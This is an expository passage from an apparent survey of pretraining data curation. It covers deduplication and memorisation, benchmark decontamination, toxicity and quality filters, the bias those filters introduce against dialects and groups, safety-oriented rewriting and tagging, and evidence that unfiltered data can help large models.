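### What deduplication does to memorisation

Models tend to memorise text they see many times, so removing copies should reduce memorisation, but studies disagree on how much. Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold by removing repeated substrings, according to *Merlin* (2026). *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of one corpus, and found only a slight decrease in memorisation. Training on the deduplicated version went through it one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition that cleaning had removed. That may explain much of the difference between the two results.

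Near-copies that survive cleaning may be another reason. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added artificial 100-token passages to the training data of four small language models, along with either exact or altered copies. They tested how well an attacker could tell whether a model had trained on a passage from the probabilities the model gave it. In GPT-Neo, a copy with ten tokens replaced at random had 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced had 19%.

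Wording seems to matter much more than meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o had 34% of the effect of an exact copy, and paraphrases by a smaller Llama model, which reused fewer of the original words, had 13%. A copy with 15 random replacements had 43%, even though the replacements badly distort the meaning.

The researchers then looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens that its developers had already deduplicated by document. They chose 100 sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times each. On average, each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Some came from a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, all written to the same template. Some developers also delete any repeated run of 50 tokens, but this would still leave around 2,500 near-copies of each sequence at a distance of 20 edits. That rule misses a copy of a 100-token passage if just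 two tokens differ, one a third of the way through and the other two thirds through.

The researchers picked these 100 sequences for being repeated, so they are not typical, though over 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. The models are a larger source of uncertainty. All four were small and had already finished pretraining when the researchers added the passages, and a large model trained from scratch might remember more of the meaning.

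*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning datasets with a lot of duplication, the number of exact and near-copies of a sequence was a good predictor of whether a model would memorise it. The models in the paper's main experiments still memorised some sequences, even though the data had been deduplicated. Deduplication is worth doing just to remove heavily repeated text, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep a private document private.

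### Removing benchmark answers

To remove test items, Datakit next deletes every document that shares a run of 13 words with one of the benchmarks. This step removed another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the corpus. Dataset labels can't reliably replace this search. Held warns that the part of a dataset labeled "train" may contain the test set of an existing benchmark.

The rule determines which altered copies of a test question stay in the corpus. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words. If someone quotes it with the 14th and 27th words changed, two runs survive, and Datakit's rule would delete the page. The rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* would keep it, because that rule requires a document to contain at least 30% of a test item's runs (of tokens rather than words), and only 7% survive here. If someone instead changes the 10th, 20th and 30th words, no run of 13 survives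 and both rules would keep the page.

A shorter run catches more altered copies, but it also matches more unrelated text, since many pages share common phrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight words that gives rare runs more weight than common ones. Changing the 10th, 20th and 30th words of the question leaves four unbroken stretches of at least eight words, so this search would find a match in each. The highest overlap in any part of that project's data was 0.026% of documents. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed overlap only for the 18 whose results they report, so anyone who later tests those models on one of the other 190 has less protection against overlap.

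Matching words can't find paraphrases or translations of benchmark questions, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that translations can still inflate scores. The developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 models therefore also compared embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the combined search removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. Those examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the questions checked, so contamination in a very small share of the training data can affect a much larger share of a test.

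That search covered post-training data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to examine Olmo 3's pretraining data, but only a 1% sample. A sample is enough to estimate how common paraphrased test items are, but a developer would have to search the other 99% to delete them all.

### Why rare content is hard to filter

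Developers train classifiers to identify hateful or well-written pages, because rules and string matching can't. When bad documents are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more good documents than bad ones. Suppose 0.1% of a billion documents are bad, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would flag 950,000 bad documents and about 10 million good ones.

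| | Bad documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter deletes 1% of the good documents, which is ten times the number of bad documents in the corpus, so fewer than 9% of the documents it deletes are bad. A stricter threshold for deletion would keep more good documents, but it would also leave more than 50,000 bad ones in the corpus.

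More of the classifier's deletions are correct when the content it targets is more common. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) estimates that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in web corpora are toxic. At 3%, the same classifier would remove 28.5 million toxic documents and 9.7 million non-toxic ones, so about three quarters of its deletions would be correct. It would miss 1.5 million toxic documents.

In practice, the filter wrongly deletes some kinds of good documents more often than others. A page on preventing suicide, for example, uses many of the same words as a page encouraging it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* estimates that 3.4% to 10.6% of pages discuss a harmful topic without promoting harm. If such pages made up 3.4% of the corpus and all 9.7 million mistakes fell on them, the filter would delete over a quarter of them. The paper therefore sorts pages into three classes, safe, topical and toxic,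 rather than two.

Another remedy is to filter twice. A broad first pass flags anything suspicious, and a more careful second pass examines only the flagged pages. The first pass used to build a test set for *Towards Safer Pretraining* cut a million random pages to about 50,000. In an earlier trial it had missed none of around 200 relevant pages, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5%. The 200 pages also came from targeted web searches, which probably turn up more obvious examples than a random crawl does.

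Whether to remove personal information sometimes depends on the type of document it appears in. A person's name beside their employer is harmless in a conference paper but not on a bank statement. The Olmo 3 project used one language model to detect personal information in its collection of PDFs and another to identify each document's type. It then applied rules based on both results, which removed 4.9% of the collection.

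### Choosing how often to use each document

Documents that survive cleaning are not all used equally. Datakit sorts them into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The quality thresholds differ between code, prose and mathematics, because a good program has different features from a good essay. The village page might go into a medium-quality travel bucket.

The Marin team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. They used the regression to guide their choice of weights for the full training run. Olmo 3's developers used a similar method with models of 30 million parameters, and then repeated the best web documents up to seven times. In one of their examples, they give a weight of zero to the bottom 40% of documents by quality score. Researchers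 disagree about whether this kind of selection still helps at the largest scales.

The weights also act as a filter, though a less visible one. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's largest model finished pretraining in November 2026 on 18 trillion tokens. If those tokens came from Datakit's pool, which still had about 23 trillion after cleaning, the model can't have seen the whole pool.

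Weights can also undo some of the earlier cleaning. An artefact in a document with a top quality score may appear seven times in training, even though deduplication reduced it to one copy. Because the regression predicts benchmark scores, it will give more weight to a bucket containing leaked test items that the search missed. It does not select against stereotypes that don't affect those scores.

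### Looking for flaws that nobody has named

All these stages require someone to have decided what to look for. An auditor can start looking for unknown flaws by reading documents at random. If a flaw occurs in a share p of documents, the chance of seeing it at least once in n documents is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance requires reading about 3,000 documents if the flaw occurs in one per thousand, and about 3 million if it occurs in one per million. The auditor also has to recognise the flaw, which is hard with a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" that looks like ordinary jargon to someone unfamiliar with microscopy.

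Classifiers can check far more documents than people can, but they check only for the categories their developers chose. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, propose that anyone who releases a dataset publish a report card showing its safety scores and how often various kinds of harmful text appear in it. These cards would make datasets easier to compare, but they would omit any flaw outside the chosen categories.

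A search index helps people look for a flaw they already suspect. One kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 23 trillion positions, this takes about 45 comparisons. Counting repeated passages can also reveal flaws that nobody thought to search for. A list of the most frequent long passages in C4 would have had the wedding-design advertisement at the top. But a scanning error that occurs 20 times would be far down the list, and stereotypes can't be counted this way because they have no fixed wording.

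### Fingerprints of a dataset

Mansour and Heckel looked for differences between whole datasets by training a small language model to identify which of three web corpora, C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb, a passage came from. All three come from Common Crawl, and their developers used similar rules and deduplication. The model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

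To find out which features distinguished the corpora, the researchers removed some of them and trained new classifiers. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered accuracy on the two corpora from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.5%. After GPT-4o mini rewrote every passage with as little formatting as possible, accuracy was 66%. So formatting explains a good part of the difference, but vocabulary and subject matter also contribute.

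These fingerprints carry over into models. The researchers took three existing language models, each trained on a different corpus, and generated text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the source of 89.2% of the generated passages, almost the same as its 89.8% on real passages. Since it had never seen a model's output, it can't have been relying on quirks of the models. The starting tokens helped it slightly, because each came from the typical first tokens of that model's corpus.

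A fingerprint can be harmless, but it can also make a model worse at predicting text from other sources. Mansour and Heckel measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. On RefinedWeb, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1, compared with 35.1 for one trained on RefinedWeb. A model trained on a mixture of seven corpora came close, at 37.4, and did better than any single-corpus model on two outside collections of text. Mixing corpora from different pipelines is therefore a simple way to reduce the effect of each one's fingerprint.

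A major limitation of the method is that it can only find differences between corpora. If Common Crawl itself has too little text from some group of people, every corpus made from it may share the gap, and no classifier will detect it.

### Tracing an output back to its documents

Auditors can also start from a model's error and look for the documents that caused it. The simplest way is to search the corpus for long runs of words from the model's answer, which works well for copied text. But a matching document may not have caused the error, since the model might have given the same answer without it, and the search may miss near-copies that reinforced the answer.

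A second way is to estimate each document's influence. One step of training on a document d changes the weights by −η∇L(d), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on that document. The loss on an output o then changes by approximately

−η × ∇L(o) · ∇L(d)

If the gradients are (0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1), their dot product is 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the document lowers the loss on the output by 0.01, which makes the output slightly more likely. A document whose gradient points the opposite way makes the output less likely.

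Brunet and colleagues estimated influence in a similar way for word vectors. Retraining word vectors takes little compute, so the researchers could check their estimates. For a large language model, each gradient has billions of components and there are billions of documents, so developers use small models as stand-ins. MobileLLM-R2's developers selected training text this way, scoring each sample by its estimated influence on the abilities they wanted.

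Influence estimates can miss errors that are repeated across a corpus. If a thousand pages contain the same error, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that measures the effect of single deletions may give all thousand a low score. Getting rid of the error would require removing all of them.

### LAION-5B and the models already trained on it

Some flaws are found only after a corpus has been released. LAION-5B, a collection of links to images, with captions, was published by the non-profit LAION. LAION withdrew it in December 2023 after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

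That is about one link in 2.5 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images would have produced about 55 million false alarms. LAION instead compared its links and image hashes with lists from child-protection organisations. This method is precise, but it finds only material that someone has already identified.

The correction protects people who train on the new version, but it did not change Stable Diffusion or other models already trained on the old one, because editing a dataset doesn't alter the weights of a trained model. People who had downloaded those models could keep using them, and anyone who had saved the old list of links still had it. To fix a model, its developer has to retrain it on the corrected data or try to repair the existing model.

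### Rewriting and tagging

Maini and colleagues kept much of the information in harmful web pages by rewriting them before training instead of deleting them. They first had GPT-4o mini score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, and used the scores as a reference for two cheaper classifiers. They then gave each page the higher of the two classifiers' scores. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones, which matters less when flagged pages are rewritten instead of deleted.

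The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite potentially harmful pages in formats such as classroom lectures and podcasts, adding context about why the material was harmful. This produced about 100 billion tokens. They also used the worst pages to create conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and educational texts on the moral questions involved.

Rewriting can lose facts too. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent. The opening of the new version explains what lynching was and condemns it, but mentions neither Duluth nor the date. Rewritten text may also contain patterns typical of the model that wrote it.

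Tagging marks harmful text but leaves it in the corpus. In one approach, researchers inserted a marker at random points in harmful passages, at about 5% of token positions, so that the model learned to predict the marker when text was becoming harmful. When the trained model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards those most likely to be followed by the marker. Tagging an entire document is fairly coarse, and some newer methods act on individual tokens.

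Maini and colleagues report that the full set of methods reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks but a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. These results are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Because the methods include SafeBeam, the reduction can't be attributed to the rewritten data alone.

### When in training to intervene

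In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether the rewritten pages, refusals and tags need to be included from the start. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One trained with this material throughout. Two others trained only on safe text at first, with the material added after 20% or 60% of training. The last trained only on safe text.

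With ordinary decoding, the models that got the material after 20% or 60% of training complied least often with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied most often. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training worked best. This is probably because the model trained with tags throughout had the representation in which a simple classifier could most easily separate safe from harmful text. A model can predict the marker more reliably when it has seen it next to harmful text more often.

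The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. With ordinary decoding, the model that had started at 20% was now the safest. Starting at 60% no longer worked as well, so material added late may be easier for fine-tuning to overwrite.

Timing is not the only thing that differs between these models. The earlier the material starts, the more of it a model sees:

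| Start of the new material | Tokens of training left | Average benchmark score | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Sam and colleagues point out that more of the material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. Quantity and timing could still both matter. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of rewritten tokens at different points in training. The trivia scores look more like an effect of quantity. The model trained on the new material throughout answered about twice as many questions as the one trained only on safe text, perhaps because the rewritten pages kept facts that filtering had removed.

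## What filters distort or discard

A filter that removes unwanted documents can also change the mix of documents that remain. Suppose a corpus has 900,000 documents in dialect A and 100,000 in dialect B, and 2% of each are abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive documents in each dialect. But it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents in A and 10% in B, perhaps because its developers trained it on very little text in B.

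| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive documents removed | 16,200 | 1,800 |
| Harmless documents removed | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Documents left | 874,980 | 88,400 |

B's share of the corpus falls from 10% to 9.2%. The filter deletes more harmless documents from B than from A, even though A is nine times as large. The ratio of B to A changes by a factor of

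(1 − removal rate in B) / (1 − removal rate in A) = 0.884 / 0.972 = 0.91

One filter like this does fairly little damage, but pipelines use several. Five of them with independent errors would cut the ratio by 38%.

A filter can lower a group's share of the data without making any errors. If a collection contains more sexual images of women than of men, a perfect filter for sexual images will lower the share of women in what remains.

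### Women in DALL·E 2's training data

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it used to train DALL·E 2, an image generator. OpenAI set the filters to miss as few of these images as possible, reasoning that teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed was harmless.

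OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the filtered data and one on the original. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the original data produced more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. The same skew appeared on a larger scale in the captions, where filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

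By the formula above, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%. That seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women much more often than others, which a count of single words would not show.

To correct the skew, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight in training. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets to predict which dataset an image came from. If u(x) is how common images like x are in the original data and f(x) is how common they are in the filtered data, an ideal classifier outputs

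P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

P(filtered | x) = f(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

The weight is the original frequency u(x) divided by the filtered frequency f(x). Multiplying f(x) by this weight restores u(x).

In OpenAI's illustration, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs fall from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, and cats rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Giving each remaining dog a weight of 1.5 and each remaining cat a weight of 0.75 restores the original balance.

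OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a single layer on top of a small CLIP model. The classifier has to be crude enough to treat a surviving picture of a woman as similar to the ones the filter removed. One that learned the filter's exact rule would be useless, because filtering makes every surviving image more common by the same factor, and the classifier would therefore give them all the same weight.

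After reweighting, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the original data and the other 1% more frequent. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, its pictures for the prompts that had shown bias also became much closer to the unfiltered model's. But reweighting only undoes the bias that filtering added. A model trained on the original data would still produce more male than female chief executives.

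### The blocklist in C4

For text, the best-known case is C4, the cleaned extract of Common Crawl. Its developers deleted every document containing any word on a blocklist first compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 made with and without this step. The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

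Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identities they checked, sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. In a sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

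The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model of the words in tweets assigned these dialect labels. If a listed word, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, also makes the model more likely to label a document as African American English, the labeling method accounts for part of the 42%.

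Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus were in African American English. Based on the removal rate, the share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist made the shortage considerably worse, but most of it came from the web crawl or earlier filters.

### What happens to models trained on the filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that the toxicity classifier Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. With filtering, the chance that the classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

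However, the filtered models were worse at predicting text, especially text by or about some groups. Without filtering, a model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English, which were already harder to predict, than for those in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but its loss rose the most, so filtering can create new disadvantages in addition to worsening existing ones.

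Human raters also disagreed with the classifier more as filtering got stronger. Under strong filtering, most of the outputs that the classifier still scored as very likely to be toxic were harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who relied on the scores alone might filter even more heavily and mostly remove harmless text, including text about gay people.

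*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a GPT-2 model detoxified after training. One method, which steers each output away from text that a classifier labels toxic, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities.

Xu and colleagues' explanation also applies to corpus filters, though their study did not test them. People who label comments for toxicity are often unfamiliar with African American English and misjudge it, and many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities. A classifier trained on those labels therefore associates both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity.

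### Removal rates in a recent crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They found about 128,000 mentions of people in each of five samples and used Wikidata to look up each person's gender and origin. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed. Its "post-colonial" category includes members of some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The Shutterstock list is the blocklist used for C4.

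| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
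| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers usually removed text about women more often than text about men, partly because of the content they target. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most was pornographic actor. The removal rates are low partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier used these five filters to remove single sentences, while C4's developers deleted whole documents.

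The last two filters, which measure quality, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By my calculation from the table, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Neither quality filter was a good substitute for a toxicity filter. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

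### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined more groups and added guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

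| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | HateBERT | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 0.1 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
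| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

According to the paper, these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are not the shares of the web that the filters would remove. But that description can't be quite right. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, and for men they add up to 77%.

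If the rates come from flagged sentences, they can also mislead about which group a filter affects more. Suppose filters flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about men, 60 of them because of a word list, and 50 of 1,000 sentences about women, 40 of them because of the list. The list then accounts for 60% of the flagged sentences about men and 80% of those about women, even though it flags more sentences about men (60 versus 40). Stranisci and Hardmeier's removal rates confirm that the Shutterstock list does remove text about women at a higher rate, but there is no such check for the transgender and regional results.

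The paper concludes that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures don't support this for the filters. The differences come mainly from the Shutterstock list. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The Central American result is suspiciously extreme. Many of the sentences behind it could come from a few spam sites, but the paper's confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent.

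Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. One sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier described how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary flagged text.

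The filters also missed material. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. About two thirds of the sentences Llama-Guard marked concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was designed to detect.

### What a quality classifier measures

Quality classifiers remove far more text than toxicity filters do, so it matters what "quality" means. A developer usually collects a small reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or worked answers to questions, and trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, analyse what this score rewards. If h(x) is how common a document like x is in the reference set and w(x) is how common it is on the web,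 an ideal classifier gives it the score

s(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + w(x))

This score ranks documents in the same order as h(x) / w(x). Suppose news reports have h = 4 and w = 4, and science explanations have h = 1 and w = 0.1. The news reports score 0.5 and the science explanations 0.91, even though the reference set contains four times as many news reports as science explanations. The classifier penalises text for being common on the web, whatever its quality.

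The researchers trained language models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring fractions of a web corpus. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss on that set eventually rose as selection got stricter. For two of them, the strictest selection produced a higher loss than no filtering.

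To explain this, the researchers divided one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter selection steadily reduced the loss on the highest-scoring text and sharply increased it on the lowest-scoring text. The highest-scoring text was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. So the classifier was selecting text similar to one part of the reference set, the part that helped with the benchmark.

They also report that a model trained on classifier-selected text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on a large "high-quality" set. But that set was itself the top 20% of the web corpus according to an earlier classifier, while the classifier-selected text was the top 1% from a second round. The comparison is therefore closer to strict versus lenient filtering than to filtered web text versus carefully written text.

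A quality score also depends on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They tested three classifiers that score how educational a page is from 0 to 5. Rewriting raised 5% to 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, from a score of 2 or below to at least 3, a common threshold for keeping a page. Some of this increase may be deserved, since rewriting can make a confusing page clearer. But average scores rose in all 26 subject areas, so a writer with useful knowledge and an informal style is at a disadvantage.

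Simpler rules also favour some subjects. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) linked web pages to their creators' self-descriptions. A widely used set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Removal rates varied less by world region, from 26% to 31%. The fashion sites probably lost more because many of their pages were product listings with little continuous text.

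### How well the remedies work

Reweighting has the best evidence, from DALL·E 2, but it can only use what the filter kept. C4's blocklist kept 58% of documents in African American English and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English, so each remaining document in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight to offset the difference. But none of the remaining documents contain the listed words, so extra weight would not teach a model how speakers of the dialect use those words harmlessly.

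Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the example at the start of this section, a more lenient threshold for dialect B might reduce B's false positive rate to 1%, but the filter might then catch only 60% of B's abusive documents instead of 90%. B would return to about 10% of the corpus, but 0.8% of its remaining documents would be abusive, compared with 0.2% of A's, so a model might learn to associate B with abuse. The developer would also have to identify the dialect of every document. None of the audits described here tested such thresholds, and Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found few attempts to protect under-represented groups from filtering.

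Human reviewers can check samples of what a filter removes and the labels that a classifier learns from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model that had labelled the classifier's training data. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, which suggests that the labels were too generous, although the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. Reviewers need to know the dialect or community they are judging, or they will repeat the mistakes that Xu and colleagues describe. Even then they will disagree. The two students in the 2026 audit gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.46).

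Better classifiers would reduce the problem at its source. While developing DALL·E 2's filters, OpenAI had people label images that the current classifier had flagged, then retrained it on their corrections. But even a more accurate classifier can't remove skew caused by the criterion itself. A filter for sexual images, for example, removes more images of women because more sexual images show women. To reduce that skew, a developer can narrow what the filter targets. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, loosening the filters for that model enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly recommend using quality classifiers to remove bad text from a large corpus, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

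## When flawed data are worth keeping

Even a filter that treats every group fairly removes some usable text. This loss matters little to a developer with a small computing budget, because training ends before the model has gone through all the remaining text. A developer with a very large computing budget may run out of clean text and have to repeat it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a large enough model would do better in that situation with no filtering at all.

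### Training on the unfiltered crawl

The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion. They applied five filters to the smallest sample, then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text when it ran out. The study's models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training time could reach, regardless of compute.

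| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words (at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of") | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

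At 15 million parameters, even after 100 billion tokens of training, the model trained on unfiltered text had not caught up with those trained on text from the four looser filters. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on text from any of the five filters. The test text came from three sources, all much cleaner than the raw crawl: C4, a collection of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic articles. So the discarded pages helped the models predict the kind of text that filters keep. Even the 72% of tokens that fail the English filter lowered the loss on English text.

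Even 87 million tokens, the larger of the two amounts, is very little text for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens for the DCLM-Baseline version, and the unfiltered text still gave better results once the model was large enough, but 100 million is also very few. The experiment mainly shows that new text of poor quality eventually helps a large model more than another repetition of good text.

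The researchers then added two kinds of junk: made-up words of three to eight random letters, and extra pages from the crawl with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the made-up words did little damage, and the shuffled pages improved the model after about 11 billion tokens of training, even with twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. With eight times as much, the model had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling.

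A shuffled page still contains information, since "France" and "Paris" appear on it together. This is evidence that a large model can learn from pages that any sensible filter would delete, though the same pages in their proper order would surely have helped more.

### How capacity keeps good and bad text apart

To explain these results, Mohri and colleagues analyse a simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold, so it represents model size. They assume that inputs from different kinds of text are orthogonal.

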